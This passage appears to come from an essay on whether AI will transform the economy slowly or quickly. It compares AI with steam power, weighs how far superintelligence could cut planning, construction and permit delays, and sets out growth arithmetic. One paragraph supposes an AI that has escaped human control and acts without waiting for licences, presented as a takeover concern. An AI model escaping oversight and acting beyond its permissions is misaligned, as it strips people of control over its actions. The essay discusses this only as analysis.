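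Steam took even longer. According to the IMF (2025), Crafts found that its effect on productivity was smaller than historians had believed and came only after 1830. That was about sixty years after Watt's patent. Few industries used steam power at first, and firms had to move workers into factories to get the full benefit.

Other historians, among them Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson, objected that national averages hide how radically life changed in places like Lancashire. Both views can be right, because the cotton mills of 1790 were the start of an enormous change even though they had done little by then to raise the average Briton's income. Generative AI is similar in that the data centre boom and AI companies' revenue are striking but still small relative to the whole economy.

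The precedent is less useful for predicting how long the delay will be. AI reaches new users over existing networks and devices, whereas a steam engine had to be built, shipped and supplied with coal. AI can also help people reorganise their workplaces, which a spinning jenny could not do.

### Whether superintelligence would remove the delays

The main reply to the diffusion reading rests on this last difference. If clever people can overcome the obstacles to using AI, but only slowly, AI far cleverer than people might overcome them quickly. It could write the software, retrain staff, redesign factories and prepare regulatory applications.

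Kapoor and colleagues call this view technological determinism. They find it among many chief executives of AI companies and, more surprisingly, among some of the industry's strongest critics. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, treats it as the last of three claims that often go together. The claims are that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Each claim could be false even if the ones before it were true.

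The reply is strongest if most of the delay is time spent thinking. Suppose reorganising an industry takes ten years: five for planning, negotiating and writing software, three for construction, and two for waiting on permits and test results. If AI did all the thinking instantly, the job would still take five years. To finish within one year, AI would also have to cut construction and waiting time by four-fifths.

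AI could probably cut some of the time spent on building and testing, since robots could build at night and better simulations could replace some tests. Other waits would be hard to shorten. For example, a trial that measures whether patients are alive after five years takes five years, unless regulators agree to accept an earlier sign of success.

The reply also depends on adoption not having to wait for existing firms. This is more plausible than the history of electrification suggests. An AI that can do everything a remote employee does could use the same email, documents and software as its colleagues, so its employer would have less to reorganise. New companies could also form around AI from the start and take customers from firms that adapt slowly. But a new company still has to win customers' trust, and in law, medicine and banking it needs a licence.

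The need for permission may be the hardest delay to remove, since good arguments alone don't weaken laws and professional rules. Competition between countries might weaken them. If one country let AI systems run its clinics and building sites and grew much faster as a result, others would find it hard not to do the same. This would take years, though probably not decades.

The diffusion reading assumes that AI stays under human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will, and much of the protection they see in slow institutions depends on it. An AI that had escaped control would have no reason to wait for a licence before acting. People who fear a takeover can therefore accept the reading's whole account of how firms adopt technology and still think slow adoption offers little safety.

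Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks they have no decisive argument. In his view, their arguments show at most that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect, and don't dispute its direction. His view seems right about the delays too. Superintelligence would probably shorten them enough that a forecast of "decades" would be much too long for many industries, though nobody has shown that it would shorten them to months. Software and finance would probably change well before medicine and construction.

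### Why capability can take off before output does

Today's slow diffusion is weak evidence against a capability takeoff because we would expect it whether or not one had begun. Suppose the chance that AI would take up only about 5 percent of work hours in August 2026 was 95 percent if no takeoff had begun, and 90 percent if one had recently started inside the AI companies. Learning that the share is in fact about 5 percent would then lower a 10 percent belief in a takeoff to about 9.5 percent.

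A handful of companies do the research that matters most for a takeoff, and they can use AI themselves before anyone else adopts it. If 10,000 AI researchers in the United States became ten times as productive, the country would in effect gain 90,000 workers, or about 0.05 percent of its labour force. Surveys of employment and output would not detect the change, even though it might be the most important event in the history of AI.

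Even a very fast takeoff could go unnoticed for a while, because in Cotra's fast scenario physical technology hardly changes at first. People who took the lack of visible change to mean that nothing was happening would be wrong until the last few months.

Sceptics have been better at predicting AI's economic effects than its capabilities. According to Williams, forecasters with a proven record in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. Statistics on jobs and productivity have shown no comparable surprise. So it makes little sense to dismiss capability forecasts because the economy looks normal, or to expect economic upheaval just because capability forecasts came true.

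Slow diffusion would matter more if it deprived AI companies of resources they need. Training runs are expensive, and if customers stopped increasing their spending on AI, investors might stop paying for chips. If Narayanan is right that AI must now learn by doing, slow diffusion would also leave companies short of useful experience. So far, spending on chips and data centres has kept rising, and the firms in the Census survey are adopting AI faster than at the start of the year.

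Even when AI begins to take over large amounts of work, output may respond slowly because the remaining tasks limit it. Suppose AI did a fifth of all the work in the economy at no cost, the people who used to do that work moved to the other four-fifths, and every product still needed both kinds of work in the same proportions. Output would rise by a quarter. If firms took ten years to make the change, it would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth during that time.

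If AI did half of all the work, output would double over the ten years, which is much slower than the four-year doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. A gain of 2.3 points would make most countries much richer, but for the first few years economists would have trouble distinguishing it from an ordinary boom, like the one in American productivity in the late 1990s.
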